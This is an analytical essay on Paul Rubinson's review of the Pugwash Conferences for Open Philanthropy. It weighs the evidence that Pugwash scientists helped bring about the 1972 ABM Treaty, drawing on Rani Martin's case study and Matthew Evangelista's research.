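# Paul Rubinson's Review of the Pugwash Conferences for Open Philanthropy, and the Case of the ABM Treaty

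## The review, the Pugwash Conferences and the ABM Treaty

Paul Rubinson's *Pugwash Literature Review* (2019) surveys what historians have written about the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, a series of private meetings where Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Rubinson, a history professor at Bridgewater State University in Massachusetts, wrote it for the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, funded it. Rubinson credits the conferences with a part in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's nuclear missiles. Rani Martin examined that claim in a separate case study in September 2022.

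Open Philanthropy wanted to learn how earlier donors had achieved large results. According to Coefficient Giving, its staff found surprisingly little research on why major funders had succeeded, so they commissioned historians to do some. Open Philanthropy gave the Urban Institute $265,833 for roughly six to eight literature reviews and case studies. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, led the project, which included Rubinson's review.

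Pugwash particularly appealed to Open Philanthropy because the funder also makes grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, such as pandemics or accidents with advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, introduced the review on 8 April in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (2019). He pointed out that Pugwash and its founder had won the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear arms in international politics. If the prize committee was right, a small, privately funded group had helped to make a global catastrophe less likely, which is what Open Philanthropy hoped to do itself.

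Karnofsky called the document "a literature review rather than a case study" and added that he had not yet seen a highly detailed case for Pugwash's impact. In a case study, a researcher takes a single outcome and looks for evidence of each step that led to it. A reviewer reports what other scholars concluded, and their agreement is weaker evidence if they all relied on the same few memoirs. Rubinson knew the field firsthand, having published his own research on scientists and the 1963 test ban treaty. But Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, a volume to which Rubinson contributed, describe the literature as scattered across several disciplines and short of detailed accounts of what Pugwash did in different countries and at different stages of the Cold War.

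Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* (2022), a list of commissioned work, puts the review under case studies, although it is a literature review. A citation of Rubinson's "case study" of Pugwash therefore almost certainly refers to this 2019 review. The list also includes a second study by Rubinson, on philanthropy's role in nuclear nonproliferation and threat reduction. That study appears to be the Urban Institute report of February 2021 that Soskis linked to in a comment on *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap*. Neither the list nor Coefficient Giving's later copy of it includes a Rubinson case study of the ABM Treaty.

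### The Pugwash Conferences

The conferences began with the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, a public statement on the danger of the hydrogen bomb that the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signatories called on governments to settle their differences peacefully, and on scientists to "assemble in conference" and discuss the threat. Nine of the signatories, including Albert Einstein, were Nobel laureates. Only one, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from the Eastern bloc.

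Russell and a few physicists spent the next two years arranging such a conference. One of them, Joseph Rotblat, became Pugwash's first secretary general and later shared its Nobel Prize. He had worked on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat (2001) recalled that British scientists had started that work because they feared a German bomb, and that the fear turned out to be unfounded. The first meeting was in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where the businessman Cyrus Eaton had offered to host and pay for it. Twenty-two scientists came, four of them from the Soviet Union.

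After that the group met once or twice a year. Kraft and Sachse count some 430 scientists who had attended at least one conference by 1967, and thirty national groups by 1971. Attendance was by invitation only. A small leadership group, the Continuing Committee, chose the guests, often on the recommendation of past participants. From 1961 the conferences also had working groups, and the organisers later added separate symposia to study particular arms control problems more closely. They hoped that participants would pass ideas to their own governments quietly, through personal contacts.

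Participants attended as private individuals, so they could not commit a government to anything, and a scientist could try out an idea without turning it into a national position. In practice, this independence was incomplete. The senior British and American members wanted some guests with ties to the political establishment, both to answer charges of bias and to reach officials. They also had to watch for Soviet attempts to manipulate the meetings, while critics in the West called them naive or dismissed them as communist stooges. The leadership was also careful with the word "peace" because many people in the West heard it as a Soviet slogan.

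These ties gave Pugwash a way to influence governments, but they also make that influence hard to measure. A scientist who advised a government could carry an argument from a conference to a minister, but might well have made the same argument without the conference.

### Official and unofficial diplomacy

Specialists sort international talks by who takes part. Track I talks are official talks between governments, such as those that produced the ABM Treaty. Track II talks are unofficial talks between people who do not represent their governments. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but officials also attend, usually in a personal capacity.

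Pugwash is a standard example of Track II, though its better-connected guests brought it close to Track 1.5. People outside the field use the terms loosely. The Chronicle of Philanthropy, for instance, applies "Track II" to the dinners in Geneva that private foundations paid for during the 2015 negotiations on Iran's nuclear programme. If serving negotiators attended them, "Track 1.5" would be more exact.

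### The terms of the ABM Treaty

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced this treaty and an interim agreement on offensive weapons. An anti-ballistic missile is built to intercept an incoming nuclear missile, and the treaty covered these interceptors and their launchers and radars.

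Each government promised not to build a defence of its whole territory. It could defend two areas, each with a radius of 150 kilometres, one centred on its capital and the other around a field of silos for intercontinental missiles. Each area could hold no more than 100 interceptors and 100 launchers. The two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, which, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the treaty, kept either side from joining them into the beginnings of a national defence. In a protocol of 3 July 1974, the two governments cut the allowance to one area each, which lowered the limit from 200 interceptors a side to 100. The Soviet Union kept the right to defend Moscow, and the United States kept the right to defend a missile field.

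These numbers were small compared with the arsenals of the time. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech of September 1967, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara said that American alert forces alone carried more than 2,200 weapons. He estimated that 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. If the Soviet Union had later fielded 200 interceptors and each had destroyed a weapon, about 2,000 weapons would still have got through, five times as many as McNamara thought sufficient.

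Several other articles aimed to keep either side from getting around the limits. Neither side could develop, test or deploy ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Neither could give its anti-aircraft missiles the ability to hit long-range ballistic missiles. New early-warning radars had to be on a country's periphery and face outward, so that they would be of little use for defending the interior. Each government would check the other's compliance by its own technical means, chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's checks. A joint commission handled questions about compliance.

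The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". President George W. Bush gave that notice on 13 December 2001. In the transcript *Bush Announces U.S. Withdrawal From ABM Treaty*, he says he is withdrawing because the treaty hinders the development of protection against missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue states". The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (2002), Bush said that "we no longer live in the Cold War world" and committed the United States to deploying a missile defence as soon as possible.

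### The strategic stability argument

In the ABM Treaty, two governments promised to leave their own people undefended. They wrote in the preamble that limits on missile defences would do much to slow the race in offensive weapons and would also make nuclear war less likely. These reasons match the two parts of what strategists call the strategic stability argument, that missile defences speed up the arms race and make it more tempting to strike first in a crisis.

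Both halves rest on a view of deterrence that McNamara set out in the same 1967 speech. A country deters a nuclear attack by having what he called an assured-destruction capability, the ability to absorb a surprise strike and still inflict unacceptable damage. Its opposite is a first-strike capability, the ability to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces. A missile defence matters because it can intercept missiles launched by the forces that survive an imperfect first strike.

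In a hypothetical case, each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 300. If one side fires everything first, the other side's defence stops 300 and 700 land. Suppose those 700 destroy all but 200 of the victim's warheads. The victim fires the 200 back, but the attacker's defence can stop 300, so none land. A defence that lets through 70% of an all-out attack can therefore stop every warhead in a weakened reply. Without the defences, the 200 surviving warheads would all reach their targets, and that prospect would have deterred the attack.

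Both governments can do this calculation, so in a crisis each knows that it will suffer no retaliation if it strikes first, and that if it waits it may be hit by 700 warheads and be unable to retaliate. Even if neither wants a war, one can start if each suspects that the other is about to strike.

The same figures lead to an arms race in peacetime. A government in this position will want to restore its ability to retaliate, and the cheapest way is usually to build more warheads. With 300 more, and the same 800 lost in the attack, 500 survive and 200 get through again. If the attack instead destroys four-fifths of a force of any size, the government needs 2,500 warheads to land the same 200. Either way, the new warheads also add to its own first strike. With 1,300 warheads it could land 1,000 rather than 700, which gives its rival a reason to build more. McNamara called this the "nuclear action-reaction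 phenomenon". His speech, which the University of Toronto has published in the form of a US Department of Defense press release, also shows how hard it was to act on this logic. He argued that a heavy American defence would push the Soviet Union to enlarge its offensive forces, and then announced a lighter defence against China.

How far the crisis half applies depends on how many weapons would survive a first strike. In 1967 the United States had 656 submarine missile launchers, most of them hidden at sea at any time, and an attacker could hardly count on destroying those. The illustration omits such forces, so it overstates the temptation to strike first. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (1990), Glenn Kent and David Thaler of the RAND Corporation modelled the question more carefully. They found that stability against a first strike was robust at the time, and that nationwide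 defences on either side would generally erode it. They also thought that a thin defence, good enough against an accidental launch or a small third country, might do no harm, although the first phase of the American plans at the time seemed to them to exceed that level. Their result supports a ban on defences less clearly than a cap, which is roughly what the treaty imposed.

People have continued to make this argument since the treaty ended. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) describes it as the long-standing logic of US policy towards Russia and China. It is in dispute again because the United States plans a much larger shield, called Golden Dome. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, object that rivals respond to what a defence might one day do as well as to what it can do now, so even an ineffective system can set off a build-up.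 Russia could respond quickly by putting more warheads on missiles it already has, since the last treaty limits on US and Russian arsenals lapsed in February 2026. They also cite the new delivery systems that Vladimir Putin announced in 2018 as a direct response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. But Putin had political reasons to blame the United States, and the withdrawal did not immediately lead to larger arsenals. Bush's 2002 statement came just after a new agreement with Russia to reduce them. The record since 2002 fits a slow reaction, mostly in the kinds of weapons, better than the quick race in numbers described in the illustration.

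Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, rejects the premise. In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World* (2026), he argues that mutual vulnerability cannot work among three nuclear peers, because any two could combine to gain first-strike superiority over the third. This is a serious objection to applying the argument today, but a much weaker one to the argument as it stood in 1972, when only two countries had arsenals of that size.

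In the late 1960s, the argument that missile defences were destabilising still needed Soviet acceptance. McNamara made the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, on 25 June 1967. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". Less than five years later, Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, whose preamble contains the same reasoning.

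## What participants and historians credit Pugwash with

Besides the ABM Treaty, Rubinson credits the Pugwash Conferences with contributing to the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground, and with helping to shape Mikhail Gorbachev's views on nuclear weapons in the 1980s. Karnofsky thought the review made "a fairly strong case" that Pugwash had pushed international politics towards cooperation and disarmament. The testimony is much stronger for some claims than for others.

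### Who vouches for each claim

The best testimony to Pugwash's influence concerns the nuclear test ban and comes from Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Wiesner went to the second Pugwash conference in 1958 and afterwards told President Eisenhower's science advisers that a test ban would not endanger American security. After the Moscow conference of 1960, he reported to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with John F. Kennedy on a ban. Kennedy then made Wiesner his science adviser. In a 1987 letter, which Rubinson quotes in his chapter of *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), edited by Kraft and Sachse, Wiesner wrote that his contacts with Soviet scientists "were very important to me in my effort to achieve a nuclear test-ban".

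Wiesner, who was close to the president, used what he had learned at Pugwash. But he was recalling his own achievement 24 years later, and his letter is not evidence that Kennedy would have failed without those contacts. Other people and pressures also contributed. The State Department's own short history of the treaty traces its origins to public alarm about fallout, as the historian John Krige points out in Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues' *Article Review Forum No. 852* (2019), a set of reviews of recent work on Pugwash. Rubinson's notes cite research by Allen Pietrobon on Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who acted as a separate unofficial go-between before the treaty. The Pugwash contacts also gave the treaty's opponents an argument against it. In the 1963 Senate hearings, conservative senators accused Soviet scientists of having lied to Wiesner in Moscow while planning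 new tests.

The testimony about the ABM Treaty is less specific. Karnofsky writes that Rubinson cites people "highly involved in the negotiations" who directly credited Pugwash with both treaties, but Karnofsky neither names nor quotes them. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, mention that Henry Kissinger acknowledged Pugwash's work. Kissinger's opinion would matter a lot because he was at the centre of the SALT negotiations as Nixon's national security adviser. But they present his acknowledgement as a sign of Pugwash's general political importance and do not connect it to the treaty.

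The main scholarly support for crediting Pugwash with the ABM Treaty is *Unarmed Forces* (1999), in which the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that American scientists persuaded Soviet colleagues who had influence in Moscow. Kraft and colleagues call the book the only in-depth study to set the Soviet Pugwash group within international politics. Later writers who make the same claim may therefore be relying on one scholar's research.

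Gorbachev's testimony is the most striking but the least specific. According to Rubinson, he told Joseph Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. Rubinson singles out two advisers who had attended the conferences, Georgii Arbatov and the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov. But Gorbachev was praising Pugwash to its co-founder, and both advisers had many other sources for their opinions. Rubinson also cites Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the antinuclear movement, who argues that Gorbachev would probably not have become such a transformative leader without the movement's influence. Wittner's claim is about the whole movement, including the mass protests, and Pugwash was a small part of it.

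### Losing Washington

Rubinson's chapter is much less favorable to Pugwash than the claims Karnofsky picked out of the review. He describes the American members' influence under Eisenhower as intermittent. In March 1960 Eugene Rabinowitch, the biophysicist who then chaired the US group, promoted the conferences to Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, who answered that he was "not at all sure" of their value. Influence in Washington peaked around the 1963 test ban and then fell quickly.

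In September 1964 Wiesner and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty cabled the White House from a conference in Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, asking President Lyndon Johnson to send a greeting. Kennedy had sent such greetings, and Johnson had sent one earlier that year. This time his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, replied that Pugwash would survive without the "banality" of another official blessing. The real reason was domestic politics, as a State Department official had written to Bundy that a greeting might hurt Johnson in an election year because of "congressional criticisms of Pugwashery".

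The best-known critic was Senator Thomas Dodd, whose 1961 staff report called the conferences a tool of Soviet propaganda and the Americans who attended dupes. Rubinson doubts that Johnson ran much risk, because Rubinson found no comments on Pugwash in the Congressional Record for 1963 or 1964, and Johnson won the 1964 election in a landslide. But Johnson believed that Dodd could destroy him by calling him soft on communism. Johnson also disliked taking foreign policy advice from scientists, many of whom came to oppose his war in Vietnam.

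The State Department also complained about the Karlovy Vary conference, where Pugwash's leaders put out a press release mentioning that one working group unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, the department's ambassador at large for Soviet affairs, told Bernard Feld, the MIT physicist who ran the US group, that the conference had been "a one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies". Feld replied that talking to some of Eastern Europe's most influential scientists was worth an occasional propaganda gain for the Soviets. Feld thought people in Washington regarded the next conference, in Venice, as a test, so he took a more pro-government line there than he otherwise would have, but Thompson complained about that conference too.

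In 1967, the New York Times reported that the CIA had secretly funded many private organisations, and the American members began to worry about the opposite accusation. Feld assured his colleagues that Pugwash had taken none of the money, and joked that the agency must have "thought us either too unreliable or too ineffectual for support".

All this limits what Pugwash can have done for the ABM Treaty. Because Johnson was avoiding it, Pugwash was badly placed to change American policy in the years before the SALT talks, except through members who advised the government anyway. But it could still have had influence in Moscow despite its loss of standing in Washington, and Kosygin was the one who needed persuading.

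### Eaton and the search for money

Pugwash was short of money from the start. Its founders first wrote to wealthy people in several countries asking for funds, and received small contributions and refusals. Eaton and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis eventually each offered to pay for a conference, and each wanted to choose where it was held.

Eaton's patronage soon became awkward. He entertained the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1959 and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize from the Soviet government in 1960, which gave anti-communists an easy target. The scientists also disliked that he loved publicity and wanted to speak at the conferences. When he asked to attend a meeting in India, Rabinowitch thought he would be "disruptive" but felt that such a large donor had a right to come, and suggested inviting him for only the last few days. In the early 1960s the US group decided to stop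 taking his money, but its fundraisers still asked him for $10,000 in 1967.

Most historians have dismissed Eaton as naive and too uncritical of the Soviet Union. In *The Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*, Waqar Zaidi argues that Eaton was genuinely committed to peace and that he and the scientists were competing for influence over the conferences. Eaton wanted to include non-scientists and call openly for world peace and disarmament, while the scientists preferred quiet statements on narrower technical and political questions. If Zaidi is right, they split partly over Pugwash's purpose, and the scientists, who won that dispute, also wrote most of the early accounts.

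Without Eaton, the US group struggled. In 1963 it approached about thirty foundations. Feld counted fifteen of these as "flops", and at least seven more later said no. Harrison Brown, one of the group's leaders, found the larger foundations "jittery and reluctant to help", and by 1965 Feld was complaining that most of his old supporters now gave to civil rights instead. Rubinson worked out the group's finances from Feld's papers:

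| Year | Finances of the US Pugwash group |
|---|---|
| 1963 | Leaders estimated that they needed $50,000; in June they had "practically no funds at hand" |
| 1964 | Income of $21,000, with all but $500 of it spent by the end of the year |
| 1965, to October | $27,793.56 received and $15,375.50 spent; $5,000 more expected, against $26,450 in coming expenses |
| 1966, end of March | $45,000 in hand |

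The 1965 figures leave a gap of about $9,000. The Ford Foundation did much to close it, and at one point gave about $20,000 a year. In 1960, Ford's representatives had told the group that it would get a grant only if it replaced its leaders with more "reliable" people, but Ford made that grant without any change in leadership.

### Karnofsky's two conclusions

Taken at face value, Pugwash looked to Karnofsky like an impressive case of philanthropic impact, because a group that could barely raise a small budget, mostly from private donors, had helped bring about agreements between the superpowers. But he doubted that a funder in 2019 could expect to find similar openings. Total giving had grown enormously, and he thought leading scientists whose meetings carried such weight would now have little trouble raising $500,000 a year, his rough equivalent of $50,000 in 1963.

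The first conclusion probably understates Pugwash's cost, because the $50,000 was the budget of the American group alone. Other national groups paid for their own scientists' travel, the central office in London had its own costs, and the Soviet group relied on its government. Nobody seems to have estimated the full cost.

Karnofsky's second conclusion assumes that Pugwash had little money because there was less philanthropy at the time. The US group's correspondence suggests that politics also mattered. Foundations had money in 1963, but many preferred to spend it on other things, and some were nervous about a group that senators called a communist front. More giving overall does not necessarily mean more donors willing to take that risk, so inexpensive funding opportunities like this may be less rare than he thought.

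Coefficient Giving now summarises the review less cautiously than Karnofsky did, writing that the meetings "likely contributed significantly to greater international cooperation and, ultimately, disarmament". The two treaties count as cooperation but not as disarmament, since the first moved nuclear tests underground, the second capped missile defences, and neither removed an offensive weapon. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Gorbachev signed, did remove offensive weapons, but the claim about Gorbachev is the vaguest of the three.

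### How much the testimony can bear

Rubinson writes that Pugwash is hard to research because its meetings were private, the organisation was complicated, and it has no institutional archive. Historians rely on personal papers, such as Feld's, and on whatever records national archives will release. Kraft and colleagues add that many relevant government records are still classified.

That means relying heavily on what insiders wrote, and Rotblat wrote more than anyone. He ran the organisation for its first sixteen years and published several histories of it. When he surveyed Western scientists in the early years, only 20% of those he first wrote to replied, so he sent a second questionnaire to British scientists asking why. He was pleased to find that 48% of them favoured Pugwash, against 27% opposed and 25% indifferent. Rubinson went back to the individual answers and found a good deal of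 unease. Of those who had ignored the first survey, 17.5% said they wanted no part in anything political, and another 7.5% disagreed with Pugwash's ideas. Rotblat reported these numbers himself, but a reader who took only his conclusion would have got too favourable an impression.

The Soviet records have a similar weakness. One of the most valuable documents Evangelista found in Moscow was a report on fifteen years of Pugwash by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet group. He wrote it in September 1972, four months after the ABM Treaty, to justify continued government support, so he had a strong incentive to claim as much credit for Pugwash as his superiors would believe. But they could check some of his claims, which makes the report better evidence than an anniversary speech.

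Participants did not always credit Pugwash with changing a government's policy. Ruth Adams, who helped to organise the first conference, told Spencer (1996), in *The impact of Pugwash*, that the meetings had "kept alive a spirit of international community". This is a far smaller claim, and she was in a good position to know whether it was true.

Kraft and colleagues make much the same distinction, between direct influence on state policy and indirect influence on the climate of opinion in which officials make policy. They think Pugwash "arguably" had the indirect kind and "may" have had the direct kind. Part of their evidence is that heads of state sent greetings to the conferences in the 1960s. But Kennedy had almost nothing to lose by sending one, and Johnson stopped when he thought it might lose him votes, so the greetings are better evidence of how respectable Pugwash was than of whether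 anyone acted on its advice. Lodovica Clavarino, reviewing the special issue that Kraft and colleagues introduced, called impact probably the hardest question of all and thought the contributors were perhaps wise not to tackle it fully.

Some later writers give Pugwash even less credit. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, find the group's reputation remarkable given its "modest impact on world politics". In 1987 the physicist Frank Barnaby, in *The Pugwash Conference Turns 30*, judged that it was already fading, with its goal of complete nuclear disarmament "still totally unfulfilled". Martin Kaplan, in *Pugwash Is Alive and Well, Thank You*, replied that Barnaby had been fair about the early achievements but had neglected the previous ten years. Some members doubted even the early achievements. Akira Kurosaki's article in the special issue describes Japanese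 physicists who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, some of whom thought that relying on them to prevent war came close to betraying the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. By that standard the ABM Treaty was a questionable success, because it kept both populations exposed to attack in order to preserve deterrence.

Krige's objection is the most relevant to the treaty. He rejects the idea that independent Western scientists faced Eastern delegates who followed a party line. He argues that Washington didn't need to coach Wiesner, who could be relied on to present the views that officials there were already discussing. If the same is true of the Americans who argued against missile defences, the argument did not originate at Pugwash, though Pugwash may still have conveyed it to the Soviets. Evangelista points out in an introduction to the same reviews that the Soviet participants did not at first accept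 the logic of mutual deterrence, and that the Americans had to work hard to persuade them to limit missile defences.

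## Tracing the argument from American scientists to Soviet leaders

Martin breaks the claim that Pugwash contributed to the ABM Treaty into four steps: American scientists came to fear that missile defences were destabilising, they persuaded influential Soviet scientists, those scientists took the argument to their leaders, and the leaders agreed to limits because of it. If any of these did not happen, Pugwash did not affect the treaty in the way Evangelista describes.

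Martin takes most of the evidence from *Unarmed Forces*, for which Evangelista interviewed Soviet scientists and policymakers and searched archives in Moscow. Martin adds a judgment of how much that evidence supports. Evangelista himself writes, in a commentary at the end of Kraft and Sachse's volume, that "a few documents and several interviews" do not amount to a history of Pugwash.

### The American argument

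American scientists worked out their case against ABMs among themselves and then tried to convince the Soviets. Many of the people who shaped American thinking on arms control had met at a Harvard-MIT seminar around 1960. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) lists Kissinger, Bundy and the economist Thomas Schelling among its participants, along with Doty and Wiesner, who also went to Pugwash. So some of the Americans who argued with Soviet scientists had learned about arms control alongside people who later ran American policy.

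Political scientists call a group like this an epistemic community, a network of experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that American arms control experts formed one, and that their ideas spread to the Soviet Union. Evangelista has long objected to applying the term to Pugwash. The ABM case supports his objection, because the American and Soviet members at first disagreed about what missile defences would do.

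Martin finds no evidence here for the claim, often made by supporters of Track II talks, that the talks produce new policy ideas, because the argument against ABMs already existed and Pugwash only helped to spread it.

### Persuading the Soviet scientists

The best evidence that the Americans changed anyone's mind concerns Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet delegation. In January 1964 he was deeply sceptical of the American case against ABMs. Later that year, after more informal meetings with American scientists, he was more sympathetic. Two Americans who had met him before and after those meetings thought the meetings had persuaded him. They were well placed to notice a change, but they were also judging their own side's success, and other sources differ about his views. Martin infers that other Soviet scientists were probably persuaded too, but one man's case is weak evidence for that.

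Much of this persuasion took place outside the main conferences. The Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, a bilateral offshoot of Pugwash, let a smaller number of scientists talk in private. Doty and Millionshchikov co-chaired it, according to slides published by Pugwash (2025). Martin credits Pugwash with these meetings too, because in 1957 American and Soviet scientists did not know each other and had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy.

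Soviet scientists might have reached the same view without Pugwash. Evangelista found some Soviet citizens, including some who never attended a conference, who turned against ABMs after thinking about the problem themselves and reading American authors. But he considered these people unusually independent. Martin thinks the others needed to hear the argument in person. American articles discussed American interests, while an American physicist could explain why limits would also be good for the Soviet Union and answer objections over repeated meetings. This is plausible, but it is mostly reasoning about what ought to persuade people, and Martin rates the evidence as weak.

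Moscow's control over its delegation makes it harder to tell whether a Soviet scientist who sounded sympathetic to an American was sincere, polite or following instructions. In a chapter of Kraft and Sachse's volume, the historian Fabian Lüscher writes that the Communist Party leadership approved all four members of the first Soviet delegation. One of them, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially a translator but was also monitoring the meeting for the KGB. Before the 1958 conference, the delegates received twelve pages of directives that covered almost every eventuality. Lüscher argues that the scientists were loyal both to the Party and to their foreign colleagues. In their reports home, they stressed the points on which Pugwash agreed with Soviet policy, which helped them justify further meetings.

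Lüscher's chapter ends in 1960, and according to Martin the government's control had weakened by the time Pugwash took up ABMs. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting them, while a military official in the same delegation argued against it. Two delegates following the same instructions would hardly have disagreed in this way, so their disagreement is one of the better signs that some Soviet scientists had come to believe the argument for limiting ABMs.

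### Reaching the leadership

The 1967 disagreement drew the attention of Soviet political leaders. Government officials attended a meeting of the bilateral study group that December, six months after McNamara had made the same case to Kosygin at Glassboro. Evangelista also argues that a KGB agent who attended Pugwash could have reported directly to the top leadership. The Soviet government's surveillance of its scientists may have helped the American argument reach Moscow, although this evidence does not show what the leaders thought of it.

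Evangelista mentions in his commentary that Kosygin's daughter, Liudmila Gvishiani, a political scientist who specialised in the United States, attended several Pugwash meetings in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Her husband, a senior official, knew many of the Soviet and American members. These family ties created an opportunity for the scientists' argument to reach Kosygin, but they don't show that it did, and some of her visits may have come after he had already agreed to arms talks.

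Soviet scientists also had personal and institutional ties to Brezhnev and to members of the government's Commission on Arms Control. There is very little evidence that they used these ties to argue against ABMs, and this is the weakest point in the chain. Martin does not count this heavily against Evangelista because Soviet policymaking was secret and little is known about the advice leaders received. That is fair, but the missing records do not support Evangelista's claim either.

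Other accounts do little to fill the gap. *Arms Control Physics*, an article in the magazine *Physics Today*, credits Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, with helping to persuade their government after talks with Americans in 1964. Its source is a footnote in a 1984 book chapter by Raymond Garthoff, a former member of the American SALT delegation. Millionshchikov himself claimed much more in a 1972 report, which according to Evangelista lists six agreements as results of Pugwash proposals, including the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and a treaty on seabed weapons. Because he credits Pugwash with so many agreements, his claim about each one is less convincing.

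Soviet officials began to use the strategic argument in public and in private talks with Americans. Evangelista takes this as further evidence that the scientists had familiarised them with it. Martin is less sure, because the Soviets may have adopted American terms only to show they were willing to negotiate.

Soviet nuclear strategy was also shifting during the 1960s, from planning to strike first in a crisis towards ensuring the country could retaliate. The argument that ABMs make crises more dangerous means little to a government that plans to strike first, so this shift would have made Soviet leaders more receptive to it. At one important meeting, the head of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who had probably discussed arms control with members of Pugwash, argued for deterrence. But much of the pressure for the change came from the military, and Martin thinks Pugwash is much less likely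 to have made the difference on this broader question than on ABMs.

### Other reasons to accept limits

Even if the scientists did reach their leaders, the leaders may have had other reasons to limit ABMs, such as a belief that the technology did not work. Existing Soviet projects had failed, and internal assessments had found effective missile defence unfeasible. A government that believes missile defence won't work gives up little by promising not to build it. Martin could not establish how much optimism about missile defence remained when Soviet leaders settled their position for the SALT talks.

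Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted an arms control agreement to improve relations with the United States. Martin doubts that this alone would have been enough, since leaders who expected to have a working defence would probably not have given it up for better relations. But combined with doubts about the technology, it could explain the Soviet decision without any influence from scientists. Evangelista lists other conditions that favoured cooperation, including the cost of the arms race, the memory of the Second World War and a rough balance between the two arsenals.

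American officials were making the strategic argument too. A chapter in PIR Center's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2024) dates the start of the US-Soviet dialogue on ABMs to 1964, the year Millionshchikov changed his mind. Martin thinks that hearing the argument from officials before and during SALT probably contributed to Soviet support for limits. Soviet leaders had good reason to be suspicious when an American defence secretary advised them not to defend their country, and they might have found it easier to accept the same advice from their own scientists. This is a reason to expect that the scientists mattered, but it is not evidence that they did.

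These explanations all concern Moscow, but the treaty also depended on what Washington wanted. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes the American side of the bargaining. In March 1969, Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen major sites. Many in Congress opposed it, and its first phase passed the Senate in August only because the vice president broke a tie. By the autumn, Laird had concluded that Congress would not soon pay for the rest. He therefore began to favour a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same low level. In April 1970, the American negotiators proposed one or two sites for each side, or none, and the Soviets immediately accepted the idea of low limits.

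The Defense Department then regretted the offer. In 1971 it pressed for four American sites to one Soviet site, because Laird now thought Congress might fund four. The negotiators spent most of a year on this proposal before Nixon and Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equal numbers. Kissinger had written in 1969 that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". According to the National Security Archive, Nixon's top officials valued the treaty because it could check the Soviet nuclear threat.

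The US Senate was therefore a major reason the limits were so low. American scientists may have had some influence on the Senate, since many experts had publicly condemned ABMs by the late 1960s, but they did not need Pugwash to do this. The bargaining also suggests a simpler Soviet motive. Laird believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a much better defence than anything the Soviets could build. If Soviet leaders believed this too, they had a reason to want a cap even if they rejected the whole strategic argument. Martin admits spending little time on the details of the SALT negotiations, which is probably the study's most important gap.

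### How much difference Pugwash could have made

Martin considers two accounts of the Soviet decision about equally likely. In the first, the leaders' technical advisers were all pessimistic about ABMs, and the leaders accepted limits because they could get a major agreement while giving up little. In the second, which is Evangelista's, many people in Moscow were still too optimistic about ABMs, and the leaders gave them up because of the strategic argument. The scientists were crucial only in the second account.

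If Martin is right, the probability that Pugwash made the difference is at most about 50%. It is lower if American officials might have convinced the leaders by themselves, or if Soviet scientists might have learned the argument from American publications. The table shows how these possibilities combine. Only the 50% in the first row comes from Martin. The other inputs are illustrative, and each assumes the rows above it are true.

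| Illustrative probability that... | Generous | Middle | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet leaders still thought ABMs might work, so the strategic argument was needed | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| American officials alone would not have convinced them | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| Soviet scientists would not have made the argument without Pugwash | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| **Pugwash made the difference (the three multiplied)** | **50%** | **28%** | **10%** |

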